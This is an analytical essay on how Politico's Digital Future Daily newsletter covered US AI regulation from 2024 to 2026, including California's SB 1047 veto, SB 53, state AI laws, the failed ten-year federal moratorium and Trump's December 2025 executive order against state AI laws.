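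SB 1047 would have required developers to write detailed safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, undergo an outside audit every year and report safety incidents, according to Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024). The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed as mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Carnegie noted that other state bills dealt with different problems, such as misinformation and discrimination.

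The attorney general would have enforced the law in court. An early version created a state body to oversee developers, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes. On 15 August, after advice from industry, Wiener dropped that body and the penalty of perjury for false statements, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The amended bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency.

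Opponents had a serious argument about open models. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece from Andreessen Horowitz, Midha (2024) warned that developers would be liable for how other people used or modified their models. A company that publishes a model can't recall the copies, so this liability might stop it from publishing. The fine-tuning rule partly answered this objection, because a company that spent $10 million modifying someone else's model would have taken on the duties itself. Neither DFD edition explains this dispute.

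### Seven months in Politico's other newsletters

In its news report on the bill's introduction, Politico said that developers would have to make sure their models couldn't help anyone carry out cyberattacks or make a chemical weapon, and that the models in question might exist within a year. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, already opposed the bill, and Wiener hoped to work with the industry.

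Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), the lead item in the newsletter California Playbook on 21 June, reported that the startup investor Y Combinator had come out against SB 1047. More than 140 startups eventually signed Y Combinator's letter. The same day, in *5 questions for Data and Society's Tamara Kneese*, Robertson (2024) interviewed Kneese, a critic of the industry, about the return of Luddite thought, dystopian fiction and her wish that the term "AI" would go away. On 26 June, the rival newsletter Axios AI+ (2024) led with the fight over the bill. Wiener told Axios that federal standards would often be ideal, but that he wasn't confident Congress would act.

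In mid-August, Politico (2024) reported in California Playbook PM that two Silicon Valley Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, had joined the opposition to SB 1047. They said the bill would stifle a young industry and make California less competitive. Wiener replied to Lofgren that he was going ahead because Congress had failed to regulate social media and other new technologies.

The same article covered a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan against bias in automated decisions. A Senate committee had estimated that the bill would cost billions of dollars, a figure she disputed. The California Chamber of Commerce blamed the cost on the bill's broad terms. A bill about catastrophic risks and a bill about present discrimination were thus advancing at the same time, and both faced business opposition. Neither became law. The history of the two bills counts against the view,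 common in DFD's coverage since 2023, that attention to one kind of harm comes at the expense of the other.

On 23 August, five days before the Assembly vote on SB 1047, DFD published Robertson (2024), *5 questions for Google DeepMind's Helen King*. King, the company's senior director of responsibility, said that people still disagreed about what "red-teaming", or testing a system by attacking it, meant. She wanted that settled "before we jump to over specifying requirements in legislation". She also praised DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a voluntary set of protocols for spotting dangerous capabilities. The interview was a good opportunity to discuss SB 1047, which would have made documents of that kind compulsory. The published version doesn't mention the bill, so readers don't learn whether King thought a law should require what her company was already doing.

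### The September edition

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9, according to a later version of the Wikipedia article. DFD finally led with the bill the following week. The edition gives a fair outline of it, including both thresholds, safety plans, liability and whistleblower protection, but most of the article is about whether superintelligence is a real danger. DFD infers from the bill's focus on large models that regulators feared a machine beyond human control, and contrasts that fear with harms already happening, such as the Dutch welfare scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

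This misses much of what the bill was about. A model could help a person make a chemical weapon without being superintelligent or escaping anyone's control. SB 1047 also wouldn't have prevented the Dutch scandal, which didn't involve a giant model or a critical harm as the bill used the term.

The arguments of the edition's two experts were just as loosely connected to the bill. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, endorsed it though he thought current AI was "mediocre". He told DFD that such systems could produce cheap misinformation on a huge scale, undermine democracy and lead to needless wars. Those are reasonable fears, but misinformation was one of the subjects the bill didn't cover. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave the bill qualified praise. She thought superintelligence within 10 or 20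 years was a serious possibility, but that it would be "silly to make policy as if it were a done deal". That is a good argument for some precaution, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to require annual audits.

DFD quoted no opponents of SB 1047. It mentioned that Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats opposed the bill, but not why. It also left out the lobbying. The Hill's *AI bills stacking up in California* reported that some of the largest technology companies had spent more than $5 million against the bill, according to state filings.

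### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday. By Wednesday, Robertson (2024), in *What Gavin Newsom just did to the global AI debate*, was treating the veto as one of several defeats for people who expected AGI soon. Senior staff had left OpenAI, and Meta's Nick Clegg had attacked former British prime minister Rishi Sunak for worrying too much about existential risk. Robertson thought the industry was now winning a contest for influence in which "well-funded intellectuals" had taken an early lead. (Instagram, which Meta owns, sponsored the edition, with an advertisement for its teen accounts.)

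Samuel Hammond, whom Robertson had often consulted in 2023, called the veto a major setback for AI safety advocates because the bill "did so relatively little and yet still failed". He worried that harsher, European-style rules might follow. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, told Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte, who covered the veto for Politico, that the bill would have "bought us some time". The center lists Politico's story under the headline "Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley Quash AI Safety Effort".

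Robertson's article explains well how the movement's standing had changed, but it gives the bill only one sentence. It also describes the losing side as people who wanted to pause AI development until worst-case scenarios could be ruled out. Some supporters did want a pause, but SB 1047 did not include one, and Hammond's remark in the same article makes the bill sound modest.

Newsom's reasoning also gets little space. Governor Newsom's office (2024) quoted him as objecting that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. This objection is weaker against SB 1047 than against a law on hiring software, where it would be strong because the harm depends on the use. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know who will use it, and testing what the model can do before release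 is one of the few precautions the developer can take. Senator Wiener responded on a different point, saying in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable" and that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Robertson expected California's next AI bill to deal with specialized uses, such as those affecting privacy, copyright and labor. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was instead a transparency measure for frontier models. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto (Governor Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025).

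### Who spoke for each side

In March 2024, Robertson interviewed Brian Chau for the newsletter. Chau was the director of the Alliance for the Future, one of the new groups opposed to AI restrictions. The group was a type of nonprofit that can lobby, and its board included the man behind the pseudonymous X account "Based Beff Jezos". Robertson asked whether it was the political arm of the effective accelerationists. Chau said that the accelerationists had views on the meaning of life, while his group was "much more of a practical organization".

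Chau's main argument was that lawmakers think of ChatGPT when they hear "AI", but write rules that also cover ordinary statistical software for logistics or data analysis. This is a useful warning about loose definitions, but it barely applies to a bill limited to models costing $100 million. Chau said he could support a law that targeted bad actors and barely affected the average user. He would oppose any ban on publishing a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make it work, and he thought the First Amendment probably protected publishing them. He also expected AI to attract a broader political coalition than crypto, because people on the left and right could see its practical benefits.

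On 2 February, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank traditionally friendly to technology companies, told Robertson that the United States needed a national AI plan like its earlier plan for broadband. He wanted public investment to spread AI through health care, education and transport, and more use of it in cybersecurity, where skilled workers were scarce. He complained that Washington spent too much time on how AI could go wrong. He was also surprised by how hostile both parties had become to American technology companies, after a hearing that week at which politicians told executives they had blood on their hands.

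No equally full interview with an AI safety campaigner has turned up from 2024. The closest is *5 questions for the AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly* (Overly, 2024), a July interview with the director of a new office in the Commerce Department. Kelly called many AI safety tools overhyped, because users could get around a model's restrictions too easily and fine-tuning could remove them. But she was an official carrying out Biden's order, and she asked Congress for a privacy law and more money for research and staff. She did not call for binding duties on frontier developers.

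Toner also did one of the Friday interviews that year, and Politico (2024) reprinted one of her answers in DFD's year-end selection. She complained that "generative AI" was the wrong category for policymakers, who should discuss deep learning in general or a particular application. In the same selection, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the term "artificial intelligence" brought to mind dangerous robots when "pattern recognition" would do. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation recalled that people in Washington in 2018 had dismissed anyone who spoke openly of AGI as a quack, and she was amazed to hear industry leaders say it was close. Nobody argues for a law like SB 1047 in the reprinted answers.

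Politico's clearest account of the lobbying again came from outside DFD. In spring 2024 Brendan Bordelon, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's network the previous October, reported that industry lobbyists had gained the upper hand in Washington. He described a loosely coordinated campaign by IBM, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

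Bordelon's evidence was that important lawmakers had changed their tone. Rep. Ted Lieu, who had once said that AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what threat a law on frontier models was meant to stop. Wiener's bill in Sacramento answered that question by naming the threats. Rep. Jay Obernolte called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. The timing fits Bordelon's account, but lawmakers may also become less frightened of a subject after studying it for a year, without any lobbying.

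### The states

SB 1047 was one of many state AI bills. A spring edition of DFD reported that every state except Alabama and Wyoming was considering some kind of AI legislation. Earlier, on 22 March, Robertson (2024), in *5 questions for Duane Pozza*, had interviewed a lawyer and former official at two federal consumer agencies. Pozza said the states' rush to regulate had surprised him more than anything else that year. California had been the first state to legislate on privacy, and others had followed with their own laws, leaving companies with a patchwork of rules. AI, he said, "cries out for a uniform approach".

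Pozza accepted some regulation and wanted regulators to state early on what they expected of companies. He said crypto had lacked this guidance and gone through years of litigation over whether tokens were securities. He also thought AGI got too much attention in policy debates compared with the slow spread of narrower tools. But the uniform approach he preferred required someone willing to set it, and Congress had passed no major AI law. If the states had waited for Congress, there would have been no new rules. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) described a third possibility, in which companies treat California's rules as the national standard.

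The spring edition covered the opposite complaint, that the state bills were too weak. It relayed an op-ed in Politico Magazine by Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology. They wrote that many bills covered only software "specifically developed" to be a controlling or substantial factor in a decision, so a company could escape the rules by writing in its fine print that a human should make the final choice. Companies could also refuse to disclose how a system worked by calling it a trade secret. Gedye and Scherer said flaws like these had made New York City's law on AI in hiring almost useless. DFD's articles on SB 1047 lack this kind of explanation, which gives readers a specific phrase to check for in a bill.

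That edition also noted that Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had doubts about his state's bill. In May he threatened a veto, and the bill died. Fortune (2024) quoted him saying he wasn't convinced "you want 50 states each doing their own thing".

Colorado went ahead with its own AI law. Tobey, Samp and colleagues (2024) explained in *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails* that the law required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to avoid algorithmic discrimination and report it to the attorney general. Companies would also have to tell people when such a system was helping to make an important decision about them. According to an article from the University of Denver, high-risk systems were those that influenced decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Colorado therefore regulated AI by its use, which Newsom would later say he preferred,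 rather than by size as SB 1047 did.

No DFD edition on Colorado's law has turned up. Politico covered the law in a May 2024 news story, *Connecticut and Colorado, two unlikely states are leading the charge*. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but Colorado delayed it, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026. Andy Jung wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026 that a federal court had blocked enforcement and that the legislature had advanced a narrower replacement, which the governor was expected to sign.

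### Europe's law and Washington's alternative

The EU's AI Act was the furthest along of these laws. After France and Germany had threatened to block it, the EU's governments agreed on a final text. "It finally happened," Robertson wrote in a short item below the Castro interview. The item relied on reporting by his colleague Gian Volpicelli and outlined the act's basic structure. The act sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses, puts requirements on risky ones and makes developers of the most advanced models disclose technical details.

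It also included an argument for the act that American coverage often left out. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition chief, told Politico's podcast that rules would encourage governments to use AI. A mayor who fears accusations of discrimination will refuse to buy a system, she said, but might accept one that has to meet legal safeguards. This is plausible for public bodies but applies less to startups, which have to pay for compliance before they have any customers. The EU began enforcing the act, which the Future of Life Institute mentioned in its newsletter in 2026.

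In March 2024, a Politico newsletter ran an excerpt from a long story by Scott, Volpicelli and colleagues on the contest to set global AI rules. The surviving copy has no masthead, so it isn't certain that the newsletter was DFD. The excerpt follows two officials at a G7 meeting in Kyoto in October 2023. Věra Jourová of the European Commission argued for binding rules with large fines and bans on the most invasive uses. Nathaniel Fick, the top American digital diplomat, offered voluntary commitments and existing law, and told other governments that Europe's rules would burden business.

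The scenes are lively, and the anonymous diplomats are useful sources on what each side said in private. But telling the story as a duel makes the American position look more like a choice than it was. Congress was deadlocked, according to the excerpt, so Fick had no binding law to offer.

By September, DFD was describing AI competition among more countries. In *Welcome to the global 'AI sovereignty' race*, Mui (2024) reported from Politico's AI summit on the idea that every country should develop its own AI capability. Nvidia, which sells the chips each country would need, was among those promoting the idea. The same month, Politico (2024) published DFD's interview with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include Apple, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft. She discussed how hard it was to make different countries' rules compatible.

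### The House report

On 17 December, a bipartisan House task force led by Obernolte published its report on AI. DFD opened with the report and said there was no chance of meaningful regulation before the session ended. Donald Trump had won the election, and technology investors were helping to run his transition. The newsletter judged the report mainly by what investors like these wanted from it.

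They liked the report's call to reduce administrative burdens, but some found it vague. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told DFD that the report recognized how much electricity AI would need but recommended nothing to speed up its supply. He also thought it stopped short of fully endorsing using AI to find outdated regulations, which the health department had tried in Trump's first term. Neil Chilson, by now at the Abundance Institute, praised the report for focusing on particular uses and sectors. The American Civil Liberties Union called it "appropriately cautious" on privacy and civil rights. The article quotes nobody who wanted safety duties for frontier models, although California's legislature had voted for such duties three months earlier.

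The sharpest complaint came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The task force had raised the idea of a moratorium but recommended only a study of existing state and federal rules. Thierer called this an "abdication of responsibility" and warned that 2025 could bring "the mother of all regulatory patchworks".

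## Trump's AI policy and the fight over state laws, 2025

The 2025 dispute over state AI laws was about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Five months after Adam Thierer complained that Congress had left state AI laws alone, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing them for ten years. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders failed to revive it through the annual defense bill in November, and in December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

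No DFD editions from after March 2025 were found, so it is unclear how the newsletter covered these steps or whether its writers expected Republicans to split over them. Politico covered the steps in other products, including Morning Tech and a podcast. The few available DFD editions come from the weeks around Trump's return to office and show what its writers expected to happen.

### The last surviving editions

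DFD's final Friday edition of 2024 described Silicon Valley as "set to effectively take power in Washington". In January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI. *What AGI hype means for Washington* (2025) examined his claim, focusing mainly on what the term meant. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who had written a book about AGI, told DFD that people should stop using the word. He suspected that Altman was using it because of a contract with Microsoft, which would lose its exclusive access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Alamir Novin of the University of South Carolina pointed out that Altman had not said OpenAI had built AGI.

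In 2023, Robertson had read an AGI clause in OpenAI's documents as preparation for a world where currencies had no value. Treating AGI as a contract term worth billions of dollars is more realistic. But Altman's claim could have been right even if he had a financial motive for making it, and the edition quotes no independent researcher who believed him.

The edition is better on what Altman wanted from Washington. He had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and predicted that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. OpenAI had hired people from Biden's chip program and from the offices of Republican lawmakers, and Altman wanted the government to clear the way for power plants and data centers. He was also counting on nuclear fusion, and DFD noted that he chaired the fusion startup Helion. The edition gives much less space to the danger of AGI. It lists existential consequences last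 among critics' worries, after job losses and social disruption, and later says that AGI might deserve attention "for safety reasons". It doesn't name a safety policy or quote anyone who wanted one.

On 21 January, Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX to spend up to $500 billion on data centers over four years. Elon Musk, then a close adviser to Trump, wrote online that the backers didn't have the money. The next day's edition, *Why Trump's AI plan just caused a billionaire slapfight* by Robertson (2025), opens with the quarrel but is mostly an interview with Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School. Mollick said that the investment had "no policy piece to go with it" and complained that nobody in the race had described what the world would look like afterward.

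The surviving editions mention the repeal of Biden's AI order only in Mollick's interview, where he said it had been "rescinded and not replaced by anything". DFD may have covered the repeal more fully the day before the interview. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) reported that Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and with it the rule on sharing safety tests. Later that week, according to Hunnicutt and Shakil of Reuters, Trump signed his own order giving officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan for keeping America dominant in the field. Trump's order set a deadline for the national direction that Mollick had found missing, but it did not restore the testing rule.

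In February, governments met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley Park summit. Politico's *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025), which was probably also a DFD edition, presented the meeting as a failed attempt at compromise. French President Emmanuel Macron promised to simplify European rules, and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Politico that the AI Act should not put "any extra burden" on companies. Vice President JD Vance then "blew that European diplomacy out of the water". He told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025).

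The disagreement over AI policy did not divide neatly between America and Europe. Britain, which had convened the Bletchley summit out of fear of frontier AI, joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI agreement, while China, India and France signed it. Politico also reported that European leaders were offering looser rules before Vance spoke.

The latest surviving edition, *5 questions for Jack Clark* (2025), is a Friday interview from March with Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark expected AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. They would reason on their own for long periods and could operate drones or robots. What had surprised him most that year was that new models could notice their own mistakes and start again without being told. (His overhyped technology was virtual reality. He had bought a headset to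 play one game, and it was gathering dust.)

Clark wanted the government to help build chip factories and power plants, and to survey AI's effects on the economy. He also asked for tighter export controls on AI chips, better protection of American labs against theft by foreign states, and tests of foreign and domestic models for national security risks. He didn't mention extinction or loss of human control, or ask for binding safety duties. He may have been choosing arguments that a Republican administration would accept, since he presented export controls as a continuation of work from Trump's first term.

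DFD therefore continued to cover AI risk in early 2025, but the only detailed proposals for addressing it concerned national security and competition with China. These editions mention jobs briefly and don't mention child safety, which would later matter a good deal in the Senate. There are too few of them to show what the newsletter covered during the rest of the year.

### The ten-year moratorium

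The House passed the moratorium on 22 May as part of Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a budget package mostly about taxes and immigration. The vote was 215 to 214, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

The moratorium would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them. According to an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, few states would bother to pass laws they couldn't enforce. The analysis listed existing and proposed laws that the moratorium would have blocked, including direct regulation of AI developers, privacy rules on automated decisions, the right to sue over AI-generated sexual images, limits on deepfakes in political advertisements, and rules for state governments' own use of AI.

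The moratorium reached this far because of its definitions. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that an "automated decision system" was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. That would cover an ordinary credit score. The definition was as loose as the ones Brian Chau had complained about to DFD a year earlier, but this one would have stopped states from regulating everyday statistical software.

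Supporters argued that one national policy would spare companies conflicting rules and give Congress time to write a comprehensive law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025). But Congress had passed no broad AI law in the two years since Altman's first hearing, and companies protected from state rules would have had less reason to want one. Tom Kemp, who ran California's privacy agency, said that "there's nothing to fall back on" if state protections were removed, according to *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Blocking state rules would have created the uniform approach that Duane Pozza had asked for in DFD in 2024, but without federal rules to replace them.

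Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so states would have to weigh their AI laws against their grants. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, asked for clearer wording. According to the IAPP, which cited Politico's reporting, the question was whether the condition applied to $42 billion in broadband funds or only to $500 million.

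By then the Republican split was public. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* named five Republican senators who had objections (Rick Scott, Josh Hawley, John Cornyn, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson) and reported that 40 state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against the provision. Hawley vowed on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide, to remove it from the bill. On 27 June, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats seemed ready to remove it, so only a handful of the 53 Republicans had to join them. Rand Paul said he would. Cornyn worried about what would happen to a new AI law in Texas, Cruz's state.

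On 30 June, Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise. It cut the ban to five years and added exemptions for laws protecting children, artists and workers and laws against identity theft, according to Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025). Blackburn had been worried about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from AI imitation. But EPIC (2025), a privacy group, pointed out that the exemptions applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Both groups opposed any moratorium, but EPIC's objection is strong. A law against imitating singers is meant to burden software that imitates them, so a court could have found that the exemption written for the ELVIS Act didn't protect it.

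The compromise failed to win support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 the next day to strike the provision. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz had enough Republican support on 30 June to be negotiating over details, and once the compromise failed, senators who favored preemption had little to gain from voting to keep the provision.

DFD had described one part of this split in its 2022 interview about Wells King's coalition of security hawks and social conservatives. Hawley and Blackburn fit that description well. Paul, a libertarian, doesn't, and MultiState noted that some Republicans objected on grounds of states' rights, which Robertson's account of King's coalition didn't include. The surviving editions from January 2025 covered a different conflict among Trump's supporters, between Musk and Altman. The prediction that Silicon Valley would take power in Washington was more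 accurate about the White House than about the Senate.

### From the Action Plan to the December order

Three weeks after the vote, the White House tried again to stop states from regulating AI, this time in its 28-page AI Action Plan of 23 July, Andrews reported in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. The plan called for funding decisions to take a state's "AI climate" into account, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The summary also lists research on how models work internally, evaluations of models, national security assessments and biosecurity measures, which overlap considerably with what Clark had asked for in March. So despite Vance's speech in Paris, federal policy kept some of the work that AI safety advocates wanted, as security measures and without legal duties on developers.

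California went ahead with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. The law regulates AI developers directly, so the House's moratorium would have prevented California from enforcing it.

In November, House Republican leaders were again considering preemption of state AI laws, this time by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to reports on 17 November. Trump backed the idea on Truth Social the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress passes the defense act every year, so its leaders often attach measures that might fail alone, and the 2023 act already included some AI rules.

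Politico's best surviving account of the November attempt is Miller (2025), *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil*, an edition of Morning Tech, its newsletter for paying subscribers. Gabby Miller reported on 20 November that Brendan Bordelon and Christine Mui had obtained a draft executive order. The draft would have a Justice Department task force challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary publish a review of "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with strict rules could lose broadband money, a threat Cruz had also used in June. The draft also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

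Miller also explained why the defense bill was a difficult route. Both parties' leaders on the armed services committees had to agree, and probably those on the commerce committees too. Democrats were reluctant to override the states while no federal rules existed. A person familiar with the talks said it was "hard to see this coming together", and the effort failed. Politico's reporters had judged its chances correctly, although Miller's edition focuses on Democrats and committee procedure. It covers Republican dissent only by quoting Trump, who said that some "very well-meaning senators" wanted every state to have a say and that he wasn't going to allow it.

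When congressional leaders left preemption out of the defense bill, Fox News identified Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson as the Republicans who had banded together against the original moratorium. Hawley told Fox that he agreed Congress should set one national standard, and that it could start by banning chatbots for minors. Trump's argument in Morning Tech was that preemption was essential for beating China. More than 250 groups, including unions and the AI Now Institute, wrote to Congress in defense of state laws on "safety, fairness, and accountability". Nobody in Miller's edition mentions AI escaping human control, though several state laws at stake, SB 53 among them, dealt with frontier models. (The complete copy of this edition survives because an employee of Demand Progress, one of the groups that signed the letter, forwarded it to himself.)

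Trump signed the executive order on 11 December with Cruz beside him, as a photograph in National Journal's *Reshaping Federal AI Strategy* shows. States had passed dozens of AI laws that year, according to Politico Pro's *AI laws surge in states as Trump signs executive order*. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law, so its effect depended on what the agencies did and whether judges agreed with them. Miller and Bordelon discussed the fight as guests on Politico's technology podcast that month. Politico (2025) later corrected the episode, which had misdescribed Andreessen Horowitz's position on preemption.

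### Preemption in 2026

The administration had some success in court. The Justice Department joined the case against Colorado's AI law in 2026, the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

Congress had several competing bills by June 2026, according to Jung's article for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Jay Obernolte, whose task force had recommended only further study in 2024, was sponsoring the Great American AI Act with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It would create "one national standard" but compromise on how much state law it overrode and for how long. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would have a federal AI center help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thought this would let federal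 agencies occupy the whole field and displace state law by implication. That seems doubtful, because voluntary advice gives a court little reason to strike down a binding state rule.

I found no report that Congress passed any of these bills. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, and that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The Democratic victory makes a bare moratorium less likely but doesn't rule out preemption, since Cantwell and Trahan are Democrats and their party objected in 2025 to overriding state laws with no federal rules to replace them.

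### What happened to the newsletter

The last surviving edition signed by Robertson is from 22 January 2025, and it is unknown when he stopped writing DFD. That edition's contact list also included Mohar Chatterjee, Stephen Heuser, Nate Robson, Daniella Cheslow and Christine Mui. Schreckinger, who had written two editions a week at the start, was no longer listed. His last surviving signed edition is the December 2023 interview with Bordelon, so he left the list at some point in the next thirteen months.

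Several people on the January list later changed roles or left. Roush (2025) reported for Talking Biz News that Cheslow, the deputy technology editor, took over Politico's national security newsletter in August 2025. In *Politico global tech editor Heuser among the departures*, Roush (2026) reported that Heuser, who had designed DFD, left the company in a restructuring. The March 2026 notice of his departure doesn't cover the restructuring's effect on DFD.

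Aaron Mak may be a later DFD author. An excerpt from Mak's *A rulebook for the AI in your glasses* survives on the website of the NewDEAL Forum, a group of state and local officials. The excerpt describes the forum's report on how local governments should use AI and doesn't mention glasses, which suggests it was a short item below the lead story, a format DFD used. But Mak wrote that the forum had shared the report exclusively with the Morning Tech team, so the newsletter may have been Morning Tech, or DFD may have been relaying a colleague's story, as it often did. The website's date of 28 October 2026 is wrong, because an archived copy from July already had the excerpt. References to Trump's executive order and to a mayor-elect in Albany suggest it was written in December 2025.

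Politico was also adding technology newsletters for paying readers alongside DFD. In March 2025 it gave readers of California Playbook PM a two-week preview of California Decoded, a new daily for Pro subscribers. In one preview edition, Chase DiFeliciantonio led with two California Democrats who supported Melania Trump's campaign for a federal law against deepfake pornography. One of them, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that technology policy works best when it is consistent across the country. She had also written one of California's most ambitious AI bills. Federal preemption threatened work like hers, but she could still see the appeal of a national rule, provided that it actually regulated the technology.

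Morning Tech got a new lead writer that autumn (Roush, 2025, *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter*). By December 2026, Politico was also using the name "Decoded by POLITICO". It was about to add Code & Counsel, a newsletter on technology cases and enforcement for lawyers and executives (Roush, 2026, *Politico is launching a tech legal newsletter*). The preview was free, but readers would have to pay from 2027. Its editor, Nate Robson, was on DFD's January 2025 list, and the executive in charge, Chris Cadelago, oversaw global technology and California. The announcement doesn't mention Digital Future Daily, and no notice has surfaced that Politico closed it, renamed it or merged it into Decoded.
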